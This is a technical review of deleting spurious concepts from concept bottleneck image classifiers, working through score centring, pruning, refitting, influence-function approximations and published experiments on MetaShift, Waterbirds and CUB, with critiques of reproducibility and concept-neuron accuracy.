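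The shift is just large enough to correct the prediction for one chosen image, and it may make other predictions worse. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend checking each edit on validation images. On those images, their own five edits corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong.

### What a score of zero means

In the worked example, a lake score of 0 meant that there was no lake. A real concept score of 0 rarely means that the concept is absent, and this affects what a deletion does.

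Oikarinen and colleagues standardise their scores, so zero is the average over the training images. Suppose a quarter of the training photographs show a lake and have a raw score of 1, and the rest have a raw score of 0. The standardised scores are then about 1.73 with a lake and −0.58 without one. If the weight is 1.2, a lake adds 2.08 to the waterbird score and the absence of a lake subtracts 0.69. Deleting the concept removes both effects, so the waterbird score for a waterbird in a forest rises by 0.69, whereas in the table it did not change. This is also how deleting "lake" corrected the prediction for the duck on the lawn in the first section.

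For the same reason, setting the hat score to 0 had the same effect on the final layer as giving the photograph the average hat score. That average is close to the score for absence when few photographs show the concept, but halfway between absent and present when half of them do.

Raw CLIP scores, which Yang and colleagues use, cause a bigger problem. They vary little from image to image, and even good matches score low, as the presence filter's cut-offs of 0.25 to 0.28 suggest. Suppose "lake" has a mean score of 0.20, a spread of 0.02 and a weight of 10 for "waterbird". It adds 10 × 0.20 = 2.0 to the waterbird score of an average image, and this contribution varies by only about 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 depending on how much the image resembles a lake.

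Training set every other weight with that 2.0 included in the waterbird score. Zeroing the "lake" weight subtracts about 2.0 from that score for every image, with or without a lake. If "landbird" has no weight on "lake", a waterbird image that was classified correctly by a margin of 1.5 is now misclassified by 0.5. The user wanted to remove a signal of about 0.2 but also removed a near-constant of about 2.0, so many predictions may change for reasons that have little to do with lakes.

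The remedy is to replace the score with its training average μ_j instead of zero, which amounts to moving the average contribution into the constant:

w_kj → 0 and b_k → b_k + w_kj μ_j

"Waterbird" then keeps its 2.0 and loses only the part that varies. Standardised scores make this correction unnecessary, because their average is already zero.

Normalising can have a similar effect. Suppose "webbed feet" also averages 0.20 and has a weight of 5, so the two concepts together contribute 3.0 on average. Pruning "lake" cuts this to 1.0. Normalising triples the other weight to 15 and brings the average back to 3.0. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they normalise because of the imbalance between class weights, and with raw scores, correcting it could account for much of the benefit. With standardised scores, pruning doesn't change a class's average score on the training images, so normalising only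 amplifies the remaining concepts.

*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) defines zero in yet another way, by rescaling each concept's CLIP scores so that the lowest in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Zero is then the score of the least lake-like training image, even if that image contains some water.

In their model, setting a score to zero and setting weights to zero are also no longer the same edit. The concept scores pass through a small layer of nodes, which combine single concepts with pairs of concepts. A node with two concepts might compute:

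0.4 × lake + 0.2 × webbed + 0.1 × min(lake, webbed) + 0.3 × max(lake, webbed)

The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. If the lake score is 0, the minimum is 0 and the maximum equals the score for webbed feet, so the node outputs 0.5 × webbed. Kazmierczak and colleagues instead zero every weight that involves the deleted concept, including those on pairs, which leaves 0.2 × webbed. They then rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1 again, so the node outputs 1.0 × webbed. This rescaling resembles normalising in Post-hoc CBM, but it happens in every node that used the concept, so it isn't limited to one class.

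### Refitting the final layer, or estimating the result

All the edits so far leave most weights as they were. The alternative is to drop the neuron and fit the final layer again on the remaining scores, s_−j:

new W_F, b = the values that minimise Σ_i loss(W_F s_−j(x_i) + b, y_i) + sparsity penalty

Refitting the final layer, unlike pruning, requires the training images and their labels. It can change every remaining weight and constant, so it restores the balance between classes without a separate correction. It can also give weight to a concept that had none, such as "reeds", which may make the model rely on the background again.

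In Label-free CBM, deleting a concept does not require refitting the other concept neurons. The training objective is a sum with one term per concept, and each row of W_c affects only its own term, so deleting "lake" does not change what the "webbed feet" neuron should learn. But in models trained on human concept labels, one network usually learns all the concepts together, so removing one concept's labels can change the scores of the others. An exact deletion then requires retraining both stages. Hu and colleagues report that this took 87 minutes for the bird photographs in CUB and more than four hours for a set of knee X-rays.

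Hu and colleagues avoid the wait with influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how fitted parameters would change if the training data changed. They take one step from the old weights:

W_new ≈ W_old − H⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the training loss without the deleted concept, measured at the old weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. For an example with a single weight, suppose that after "lake" is deleted, the loss has slope −0.3 and curvature 0.5 at a "webbed feet" weight of 0.6. The step moves the weight to 0.6 + 0.3/0.5 = 1.2. This is the exact minimum if the loss is a parabola and an approximation otherwise.

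Deleting a concept changes the number of parameters, which influence functions can't handle. Hu and colleagues therefore keep a row of zeros where the concept was, update the model, and then remove the row. They prove in a lemma about zeroed inputs that the extra row doesn't change the class scores. They update the concept predictor first, and then the final layer using the new concept scores. Since the Hessian H takes a lot of computation to invert and sometimes has no usable inverse, their faster version replaces it with a simpler approximation.

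They tested the approximation by deleting ten randomly chosen concepts out of 112 from a CUB model. Full retraining reached an F1 score (a measure that balances precision and recall) of 0.781, and the approximation reached 0.779 in about 35 seconds. For the X-rays, they deleted one concept of ten, and full retraining scored 0.845 and the approximation 0.840. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, an extended version of this work, adds a test with ten rounds of edits, each starting from the previous round's approximate model. For concept deletions, the approximation scored below full retraining by a roughly constant amount, so its errors did not build up.

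These experiments show that the method closely approximates retraining. They don't show that it removes a shortcut, because the deleted concepts were random or artificially corrupted, and a close approximation of retraining should leave in place any shortcut that retraining would. The method is also poorly suited to sparse final layers. It assumes a loss with second derivatives, but a penalty on the absolute values of the weights has none at zero, where most of the weights in a language-generated CBM are. It is also less useful for these models because they can be retrained quickly. With the image features and CLIP scores saved, Oikarinen and colleagues could train the concept neurons and final layer in under four hours, even on ImageNet.

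### The residual predictor

None of these edits changes the residual predictor in Post-hoc CBM, which computes its contribution from the backbone's features without using W_F or the concept scores. Suppose in the worked example it adds 0.7 to "waterbird" whenever the background is water. After the user prunes "lake", the landbird on a lake scores 0.7 for "waterbird" and 0.6 for "landbird", so the model still misclassifies it.

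The concept weights can't be used to detect this, because they are the same with and without a residual predictor. How much the residual predictor relies on lakes is hard to predict. It was trained to correct the concept part while "lake" was still there, so using the same information again may have added little. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that some reliance remains, and in their controlled tests pruning did help less when the model had a residual predictor.

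Retraining the residual predictor after the deletion could make the model rely more on the background. The predictor would learn from the same photographs, alongside a concept part that no longer uses "lake", so the background would be one of the most useful features for reducing the remaining errors. The user can instead remove the residual predictor and give up the accuracy it adds.

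## Does deletion help when the rest of the model is left alone?

Pruning deletes a concept by setting a few weights to zero and changes nothing else. It takes seconds and needs no training images, but published results have been mixed. In one test, volunteers who had never seen the test data used pruning to raise accuracy on the affected class by about ten percentage points. In another, pruning "cat" reduced a model's accuracy on photographs of beds from 78% to zero.

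### Pruning a concept known to be spurious

Yuksekgonul and colleagues first tried pruning in cases where they already knew which concept was spurious. They built ten scenarios from MetaShift, each with five classes. In each scenario, one class, called the shifted class, always appears with the same concept in training but with a different one in the test. For example, beds might appear with cats in training and with dogs in the test. The edit prunes the shifted class's weight on the concept it appeared with in training.

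The researchers measured the effect of deletion with and without normalising, which rescales the class's remaining weights to restore the total from before the deletion. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on photographs from the test domain, which a user usually doesn't have. The concept scores came from labelled example images of 170 concepts, so this test didn't use a language model.

| Class and companion in training | Companion in test | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and normalised | Fine-tuned |
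|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, dog | cat | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 92.0% |
| Bed, cat | dog | 68.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Table, dog | cat | 52.0% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| Table, cat | dog | 66.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| Table, books | dog | 60.0% | 58.0% | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| Table, books | cat | 62.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Car, dog | cat | 71.8% | 71.8% | 74.4% | 94.9% |
| Car, cat | dog | 62.0% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
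| Cow, dog | cat | 77.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Keyboard, dog | cat | 62.0% | 58.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Average, as published | | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |

Pruning alone helped little. It raised accuracy in five scenarios, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three. Most of the total gain came from the scenario in which cars had appeared with cats, and the other nine gained 0.6 points on average. (The ten pruning results in the table average 67.7%, slightly less than the published average of 68.6%.) Pruning with normalising made no scenario worse, and its average gain of 9.3 points was almost half that of fine-tuning.

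The individual figures all correspond to whole numbers of photographs out of 50, 39 or 36, so they must describe the shifted class alone. A model can become more accurate on tables by predicting "table" more often, while becoming less accurate on the other four classes. Normalising could have this effect because it enlarges every remaining weight for the class, but accuracy on tables alone can't show whether it did.

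The same models with a residual predictor gained less, 1.7 points from pruning and 5.8 with normalising.

### Thirty people choose what to prune

Outside a controlled test, users have to identify spurious concepts themselves, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked 30 machine learning researchers and practitioners to do this for nine new MetaShift models. In one model's training images, every keyboard appeared with a cat. In others, every fork appeared with a tomato or every car with snow. The concept names came from ConceptNet and the concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder, so these models are closer to a language-generated CBM than those in the first test.

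For each model, the participants saw the names of the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the shifted class. They were asked to remove concepts that might hurt the model's performance in the real world, and advised to look for ones that seemed unrelated to the class. They saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine models.

Participants pruned an average of 3.65 concepts per model in 34 seconds. Accuracy on the shifted class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Randomly pruning the same number from the same ten concepts lowered it to 60.4%, so the gain depended on which concepts people chose. A greedy procedure that picked concepts by their effect on test accuracy reached 74.0%, and fine-tuning reached 82.4%. All 30 participants improved the average over the nine models, but only eight improved every model.

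The gains were uneven. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 52.0% to 78.7%, presumably because people could easily tell that a cat is not part of a keyboard. Accuracy on televisions, which had always appeared with fireplaces, rose only from 42.0% to 45.9%. Choosing better concepts to delete would hardly have helped with televisions, since the greedy procedure reached only 48.3%, while fine-tuning reached 88.0%. On couches, people reached 75.1% and the greedy procedure reached 88.2%, so people had missed at least one useful deletion.

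In this study, overall accuracy across the five classes rose from 80.3% to 82.2%, averaged over the nine models. A gain of 9.9 points on one class out of five should add about 2.0 points to the total, and the total rose by 1.9. Average accuracy on the other four classes therefore hardly changed, and the models were not just choosing the shifted class more often.

With a residual predictor, the participants' edits raised accuracy on the shifted class from 64.2% to 73.6%, almost as much as without one. This gain is larger than the controlled test suggests, and it means a residual predictor doesn't always undo much of the benefit.

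Part of the task was easier than a real audit, because participants knew that something might be wrong with one particular class and had only ten concepts to read. A user of a model with hundreds of classes would have to find that class first.

### A reproduction in which pruning failed

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated these experiments. They confirmed that Post-hoc CBMs roughly preserve accuracy and can work without labelled concept data, but they could not confirm the claim about editing.

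| Experiment | Edit | Original accuracy | Reproduced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious concept | Unedited | 65.6% | 86.37% |
| | Pruned | 68.6% | 86.39% |
| | Pruned and normalised | 75.0% | 86.38% |
| User study | Unedited | 62.0% | 82.2% |
| | Random pruning | 60.4% | 74.1% |
| | Pruning by users | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| | Greedy pruning | 74.0% | 74.7% |

The edits changed almost nothing in the controlled test, but they clearly made the models worse in the user study, where people did slightly worse than chance. The participants' judgement can't be the main reason, because greedy pruning, which uses test accuracy, also lost 7.5 points. The problem is therefore in the models or in the way the edit works on them.

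The two sets of figures probably don't measure the same thing. The reproduced models start above 80%, which is far from the original accuracy on the shifted class but close to the original accuracy on all five classes (80.3% in the user study). If Midavaine and colleagues counted all five, any effect on the shifted class would look five times smaller. That still wouldn't explain the results, because the original gain of 9.3 points from normalising would have appeared as about 1.9 points, and they found 0.01. The loss of 8.9 points in the user study is even harder to explain this way, because if it all came from the shifted class, that class lost about 44 points.

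The set-ups also differed. The original test used ten scenarios and a backbone trained on ImageNet, while the reproduction's repository, dgcnz's *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, runs the controlled test on six scenarios with one random seed and a CLIP backbone. Midavaine and colleagues list missing details and missing code among the problems they met. In the README for the original code, Yuksekgonul and colleagues give download links for several datasets but not for MetaShift, and describe no editing script. They also recommend the reproduction as a very detailed study.

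The backbone and the scale of the scores may matter more than the number of scenarios. Pruning a positive weight lowers the class's score on images where the concept score is above zero and raises it where the concept score is below zero. For accuracy on keyboards to improve, some photographs of keyboards must have had a negative score for "cat", so the absence of a cat lowered their score for "keyboard".

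CLIP's similarities are normally all positive, typically between 0.1 and 0.3 (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*). If a model uses them unchanged, pruning any concept with a positive weight for "keyboard" lowers the "keyboard" score on every photograph, so the model cannot recognise more keyboards than before. It could still improve slightly on the other classes. The losses from user, random and greedy pruning in the reproduction all fit this pattern.

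The original user study also used CLIP concepts, so it should have had the same limit. Its gains would make sense if the code centred the scores around zero or rescaled the remaining weights after each edit. Neither step appears in the study's description, and another team could easily miss such a detail when rebuilding the experiment. This explanation comes from the formula, and nobody has yet tested it by comparing the two versions.

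### When the bed class falls to zero

Bénard and colleagues pruned MetaShift models to compare an ordinary linear CBM with their own Hoeffding CBM, which adds up a fitted curve for each concept instead of a weight times a score. They limited both models to about ten concepts per class, then zeroed the contributions of spurious concepts for the shifted class, without normalising or retraining. Their figures cover all five classes.

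Pruning lowered the linear model's average accuracy over six scenarios from 85.0% to 78.1%, and the Hoeffding model's from 84.8% to 83.1%. Bénard and colleagues reasonably present the Hoeffding model's smaller drop as robustness, but pruning was supposed to raise accuracy on these shifted test images. It did so in only one of the Hoeffding model's six scenarios, by 0.4 points, and in none of the linear model's.

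The worst losses were on beds. In the scenario with cats in training and dogs in the test, pruning "cat" from the linear model had these effects:

| Class | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 96% | 97% |
| Bed | 78% | 0% |
| Car | 93% | 93% |
| Cow | 94% | 94% |
| Keyboard | 92% | 98% |
| All classes | 90.6% | 76.4% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the same shift, and there pruning raised accuracy on beds from 68% to 70%.

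Before the edit, Bénard and colleagues' linear model recognised 78% of the beds in the test photographs, which show beds with dogs. Their conclusion that the model had relied entirely on the shortcut therefore can't be quite right as it stands. A model that recognised beds only by their cats should have done badly even before the edit, unless its "cat" neuron also responds to dogs. This is possible, since both are furry animals lying on bedding.

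The collapse could also happen because pruning removes a near-constant contribution to the class score when concept scores are not centred on zero, as in the previous section's example with raw CLIP scores. Without that contribution, "bed" may score below some other class on every image, even when the remaining concepts describe the bed quite well. An accuracy of exactly zero suggests this more than a lack of information, because a model that was guessing would get some beds right. The small improvement on keyboards is also consistent with this explanation, since a lower "bed" score would exceed the "keyboard" score less often.

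Both explanations may be partly true. Replacing the "cat" score with its training average instead of zero would help tell them apart. If accuracy on beds stayed near zero, the model had little else to recognise them by. If it recovered, most of the damage came from the missing constant.

A further test used CIFAR-10, where training and test images come from the same source. Bénard and colleagues removed concepts that counted in favour of a class but made no sense for it, such as "fender" for dogs and "horse's foot" for frogs. Removing 13 of these from the linear model lowered its accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%, while removing five from the Hoeffding model lowered its accuracy from 96.2% to 95.1%. Some loss is expected, because a correlation that helped in training still helps in the test. But the linear model's 11-point loss is large, given that a sensible user would delete all 13 concepts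 on sight, and it shows that a model can depend on a neuron even when the neuron's name is absurd.

### Two opposite results on Waterbirds

The strongest case for pruning comes from *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024). Like the more recent AnyBottle, its model uses a sparse autoencoder to find patterns in the backbone's features and names them afterwards, rather than starting from a list of concepts.

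The autoencoder turns CLIP's feature vector for an image, a, into 8,192 unit scores, with all negative values set to zero. It then tries to rebuild a from those scores. Each unit has its own dictionary vector, and the rebuilt vector â is the sum of the dictionary vectors, each multiplied by its unit's score. Training minimises

‖â − a‖² + λ × (sum of the unit scores)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes active units so that only a few respond to any one image. Rao and colleagues trained the autoencoder on CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images, without using the captions or any class labels.

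Each unit is named after the word whose CLIP text vector is closest to the unit's dictionary vector, chosen from the 20,000 most common English words. A unit can therefore only get a one-word name, even if the pattern it detects needs a phrase. An ordinary sparse final layer then uses the unit scores as concept scores, and the same units can be used for many classification tasks.

Rao and colleagues ran the deletion test on Waterbirds-100, a harder version of Waterbirds in which every training landbird is on land and every training waterbird is on water. They kept only the five largest weights for each class. The concepts for "landbird" were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", and those for "waterbird" were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". They sorted these by name into bird concepts and others, and tried keeping only the bird concepts or only the others.

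Bénard and colleagues ran a similar test, also without mismatched birds in training. They used the list of 533 bird and scenery concepts from Enouen and Galhotra, who retrain the model after removing concepts. With about ten concepts per class, the Hoeffding model used four that describe birds, including "duck-like body" and "hooked seabird beak". The rest were scenery, such as "harbor", "lake" and "tree", and a few texture words, such as "lacelike", which Bénard and colleagues counted as background.

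| Model and concepts kept | Overall | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover-then-Name, all | 82.8% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 98.6% | 93.3% |
| Discover-then-Name, bird only | 89.4% | 86.6% | 71.3% | 96.8% | 91.4% |
| Discover-then-Name, non-bird only | 60.8% | 28.5% | 28.8% | 95.0% | 85.8% |
| Hoeffding, all | 70.4% | 58.0% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 89.3% |
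| Hoeffding, bird only | 61.4% | 97.7% | 11.7% | 100.0% | 36.1% |
| Hoeffding, background only | 64.1% | 45.5% | 22.1% | 99.1% | 89.9% |
| Linear, all | 67.8% | 61.2% | 22.1% | 99.7% | 88.3% |
| Linear, background only | 62.9% | 61.6% | 7.3% | 99.7% | 83.0% |

Keeping only bird concepts raised the worst-group accuracy of Rao and colleagues' model from 57.5% to 71.3%, and lowered its accuracy on each of the familiar pairings by less than two points. The same edit reduced the Hoeffding model's worst-group accuracy from 34.9% to 11.7%. The edited Hoeffding model classified nearly every bird as a landbird, so its accuracy on landbirds on water rose by almost 40 points. Reporting only that gain would have made the edit look successful.

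The linear model's result for bird concepts only is missing from the table because the published figures are inconsistent. Bénard and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 50.0%, with 0% on both unfamiliar pairings and 100% on both familiar ones. They describe this as a trivial predictor with no useful signal left. But a model that always gives the same answer would get both landbird groups right and both waterbird groups wrong, or the reverse. To produce the published group figures, a model would have to detect the background perfectly, even though it had just lost its background concepts. The overall figure is believable, since always choosing one class also gives 50%, but the group figures are probably a mistake.

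The rows without bird concepts help explain why the two experiments had such different results. Without those concepts, Rao and colleagues' model lost 22.0 points overall, while the Hoeffding model lost 6.3 and the linear model 4.9. Rao and colleagues' model already relied heavily on bird concepts, so it could still use them after the scenery concepts were deleted. Its bird concepts were also unusually strong. "Gull" and "ducks" are kinds of waterbird, so they are much better evidence than a beak or a foot, though they explain less about the decision.

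The meaning of a zero score also differs. In Rao and colleagues' model, zero means that the unit did not respond, and training keeps most units at zero on most images. Deleting "beach" should therefore change little for a picture without a beach. The Hoeffding model, like CHOQOLATE, sets zero at the lowest score in the training set, so deleting a concept can again remove a contribution that the model used on every image. Bénard and colleagues' own explanation is poor calibration in models with so few concepts.

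When Bénard and colleagues refitted each of their two models on the bird concepts alone, worst-group accuracy reached 41.3% for the Hoeffding model and 35.2% for the linear one, both higher than before any edit. The bird concepts therefore did contain useful information, but the weights left after removing the scenery concepts were wrong for a model without them.

Rao and colleagues also deleted scenery concepts from both classes at once, whereas in the MetaShift tests only the shifted class lost a concept. Deleting from both classes helps with waterbirds in forests, where the error comes from "forest", not the water concepts.

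Even the successful edit left much of the background's influence. Before the edit, Rao and colleagues' model recognised waterbirds on water 35.8 points more often than waterbirds on land. Afterwards the gap was still 20.1 points, although no concept with a scenery name had any weight. The remaining units may respond partly to water, and their names may also be wrong. *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman et al., 2025) found that many active neurons in such models appear not to match their assigned names.

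### How many concepts share the work

The effect of deleting one concept depends partly on how many concepts the model uses. Bénard and colleagues cite Midavaine and colleagues' count of about 500 nonzero weights in a Post-hoc CBM for CIFAR-10, an average of about 50 for each of the ten classes. If a class spreads its score evenly over 50 concepts, pruning one removes 2% of the score, compared with 10% if it uses ten concepts. In practice, the largest weight may account for far more than an even share.

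This could be why the reproduction's controlled test found almost no change while the linear model of Bénard and colleagues collapsed. But a small change doesn't prove that the shortcut was harmless. A model with 50 concepts per class may also have weights on "whiskers", "fur" and "pet", which can still affect predictions in the same way after "cat" is deleted. Participants in the original user study removed three or four concepts at a time, which may have included some of these.

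Deletion can also work when a model has few concepts. Rao and colleagues kept five per class, fewer than Bénard and colleagues, and got the best result. After the edit, one class still had three bird concepts and the other had two, with enough weight on them to classify most birds.

Oikarinen and colleagues made the most cautious edits, five weight shifts that changed only ten weights in total in their ImageNet model. For example, they shifted the weights for the concept "a green color" to make the model predict "grasshopper" instead of "cricket".

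Accuracy on the validation images rose from 71.98% to 72.02%, a net gain of 21 correct predictions out of 50,000. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the edits involved only ten classes, with 500 validation images between them, and that on those images the same 21 predictions amount to a gain of 4.2 percentage points.

These five edits were the beneficial ones found in a quick search, so we can't tell from them how often such an edit would succeed. The validation images also came from the same source as the training images, so a user who checked a deletion on them could see accuracy fall and put the spurious concept back.

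## Do concept neurons measure what their names say?

If a neuron called "fender" helps a model recognise dogs, the neuron probably isn't detecting fenders. A user who deletes it doesn't know what information the model has lost, and the same can be true of neurons with more sensible names.

A concept neuron is inaccurate if it tracks something other than what its name describes. It leaks if it tracks the named concept together with other information that helps predict the class. These two faults affect deletion differently. In the invented example below, "water" is 1 if a photograph contains water, "feet" is 1 if it shows webbed feet, and each is 0 otherwise. The class "waterbird" has a weight of 1 on both neurons.

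| Neurons | "Lake" score | "Webbed feet" score | Waterbird score | After deleting "lake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | water | feet | water + feet | feet |
| Inaccurate | feet | water | water + feet | water |
| Leaky | water + 0.5 × feet | feet + 0.5 × water | 1.5 × water + 1.5 × feet | feet + 0.5 × water |

The inaccurate neurons have swapped names, so deleting "lake" removes the evidence about the bird and leaves a model that uses only the background. With the leaky neurons, the deletion leaves water with a third of its effect and reduces the effect of feet from 1.5 to 1, although the user had no objection to feet. Before the deletion, the accurate and inaccurate models give the same class scores for every photograph, so no test of classification accuracy can distinguish them.

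### CLIP's errors become the neurons' errors

Label-free CBM uses the cos cubed objective to train each neuron to match CLIP's scores, and its last filter drops neurons that don't match them closely enough. Neither step compares the neuron with what the image shows. If CLIP gives pond images a high score for "webbed feet", both steps reward a neuron for doing the same.

Debole and colleagues measured how often such scores are wrong, using three image collections that already had reliable concept labels. Shapes3d consists of computer-drawn objects in a room, with 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes, and the model predicts whether the object is a red pill. On CelebA, the model predicts a person's gender from 39 other attributes, such as "eyeglasses" and "goatee". The third collection, CUB, has 112 bird attributes. Every model used the concept list that came with the collection, so the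 errors can't be due to a badly written list.

They first compared the existing labels with labels from three pretrained models: CLIP, the detector Grounding-DINO, and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. In the table, precision is the share of concepts marked present that really were present, and recall is the share of present concepts that the model marked.

| Source of labels | Shapes3d, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
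|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding-DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

CLIP's figures are somewhat inflated. It outputs a similarity score instead of a yes or no, so Debole and colleagues used some of the existing labels to fit a cut-off for each concept, which a user without labels couldn't do. LLaVA also had help, because its prompt included the image's class, so it could have answered some questions about a bird's wings from the species name.

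CLIP can surely recognize "red" and "cube" to some extent, yet it does poorly on Shapes3d. Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-drawn scenes are too unlike its training images. If so, CLIP's scores may also be unreliable for medical scans and other images that are rare on the internet, even when the concepts are simple.

They then trained concept bottleneck models and measured how well the neurons ranked images by concept, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The last two columns give the F1 score for the final classification.

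| Collection | CLIP's own scores | Label-free CBM's neurons | Standard CBM's neurons | Label-free CBM, classification | Standard CBM, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| CUB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Label-free CBM's neurons are almost exactly as accurate as CLIP, as one would expect if they inherit CLIP's errors. They are far less accurate than the neurons of a standard CBM, which learned from the existing concept labels, but the two CBMs classify about equally well.

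Debole and colleagues describe the concept figures as areas under the ROC curve, where random scores get 0.5. CLIP's 0.25 on CUB would then mean that it usually ranks birds without an attribute above birds with it, which is hard to believe. The figures would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, where random scores get roughly the concept's frequency. Each Shapes3d image shows 5 of the 42 concepts, a frequency of 12%, so 0.31 would be poor but better than chance. The figures for CLIP and Label-free CBM match closely whichever curve was used.

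Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, that CLIP's scores were unfaithful to expert-defined concepts for birds and other animals. Training with a few labelled examples of the concepts improved concept accuracy by 29.95% but classification accuracy by only 3.84%. A developer who tracked only classification accuracy would have had little reason to notice or fix the inaccurate concept scores.

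### Names that no photograph can match

Some neurons can't be accurate because their names don't describe anything visible. Debole and colleagues found "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" (a measure of mineral hardness) among the concepts that Label-free CBM kept for birds after filtering. LaBo's list included "song is a trill".

CLIP assigns every photograph a score for "loud, rasping voice", even though photographs have no sound. It may give high scores to crows, or to birds with open beaks, and the neuron learns whatever pattern those scores follow. The filters don't prevent this, because a concept passes them if a few photographs have high CLIP scores for it and its neuron reproduces CLIP's scores well. A user might delete the concept because its name makes no sense for a photograph, and in doing so remove a neuron that was useful for detecting crows.

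Yang and colleagues had people rate LaBo's concepts for factuality, whether a concept is true of its class, and groundability, whether it describes the images that CLIP matches to it. They collected three ratings per concept from a pool of 477 people and counted the concepts that raters found invalid. Both checks are necessary because a concept like "song is a trill" may be true of a warbler but can't be checked against a picture. A concept that passes both checks may still be spurious. For example, "lives on ponds" is true of ducks, and CLIP can probably find the ponds in their images.

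Naming the neurons after training doesn't guarantee that the names fit either, as Byrman et al. found when they reproduced Discover-then-Name. The method gives each neuron the candidate word closest to its vector, even if none of the candidates describes the neuron well.

### Is the concept in the picture, and where?

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) checked Post-hoc CBM's explanations against the labels in CUB. It learned each concept vector from about 100 labelled images with the concept and 100 without it, instead of using CLIP's text vectors. The concept scores therefore had better supervision than those in a language-generated CBM.

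For each test image, they ranked the concepts by importance (weight times score) and checked whether the top one was present. It was present in 55.4% of correctly classified images and 49.3% of all test images. The top concept for an American redstart with a black throat was "white throat", and the top five for a brown pelican included a bill shorter than its head.

These figures probably make the concept scores look worse than they are. A concept can support a class by being absent, because a negative score times a negative weight is positive. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) gives an example from a different model, where the strongest evidence for a rose-breasted grosbeak was that its belly and breast did not have a solid pattern. Aysel and colleagues' test counts a correct inference of this kind as an error. When they ranked concepts by score alone, the top concept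 was present in 84.3% of all test images. That figure may overstate how accurate the scores are, because an attribute that most birds share will usually be present whatever the neuron detects.

The results of the location test are harder to explain away. For each concept, Aysel and colleagues computed a heat map of the parts of the image that raised its score, then checked whether the hottest region contained the centre of the right body part. They could do this for 89 concepts that belong to a particular part, such as a wing or beak. The last column gives the share of randomly placed points that would fall in a region the size of the hottest one.

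| Share of image in the hottest region | Contained the right body part | Random point |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 25% |
| One half | 59.0% | 50% |

The heat maps did only slightly better than random points, and the real baseline is probably higher because photographers tend to put the bird near the middle. The map for "grey leg" on a nuthatch covered the whole bird. Another map, for "blue crown", highlighted an area around the leg.

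This happens partly because the backbone averages its features over the whole image before the model computes any concept scores. A concept vector can therefore separate images with grey legs from images without them by using anything that tends to accompany grey legs, including the rest of the bird and its surroundings. Aysel and colleagues point to such natural correlations as a cause. Their test images came from the same source as the training images, so a score based on those correlations could still often agree with the labels.

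### Measures of leakage

If the "grey leg" score also reflects the rest of the bird, the final layer can use that extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures this with mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b. Let c_j be the true value of concept j, ĉ_j the model's score for it, and y the class. Apart from normalising constants, the two measures are:

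concept-task leakage = average over concepts of [I(ĉ_j; y) − I(c_j; y)]

interconcept leakage = average over pairs of concepts of [I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j)]

Concept-task leakage is how much more information the scores give about the class than the true concepts do. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and knowing whether a photograph shows webbed feet identifies the class correctly 80% of the time for both types of bird. This knowledge gives 0.28 bits of information about the class. If the "webbed feet" score also reflects water and identifies the class correctly 95% of the time, it gives 0.71 bits, so the leakage is 0.43 bits.

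Interconcept leakage is how much more information two concept scores contain about each other than the true concepts do. It is the more useful measure before deleting a concept, because it can show that the "webbed feet" score contains more information about "lake" than it should.

Both measures can miss leakage when a neuron is inaccurate. Suppose the "webbed feet" neuron responds only to water, and that water and actual webbed feet each predict the class correctly 80% of the time. The neuron's score and the true concept then each carry 0.28 bits of information about the class, so the neuron's concept-task leakage is zero, even though all of its information about the class comes from the background.

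*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both measures for four kinds of model, each trained once. An ordinary CBM scored 0.052 for concept-task leakage and 0.012 for interconcept leakage. A probabilistic CBM had the highest values, 0.108 and 0.041. An energy-based CBM scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. A deletion may therefore fail even when leakage is low, because the model may be able to bypass its concepts, as Post-hoc CBM can with its residual predictor.

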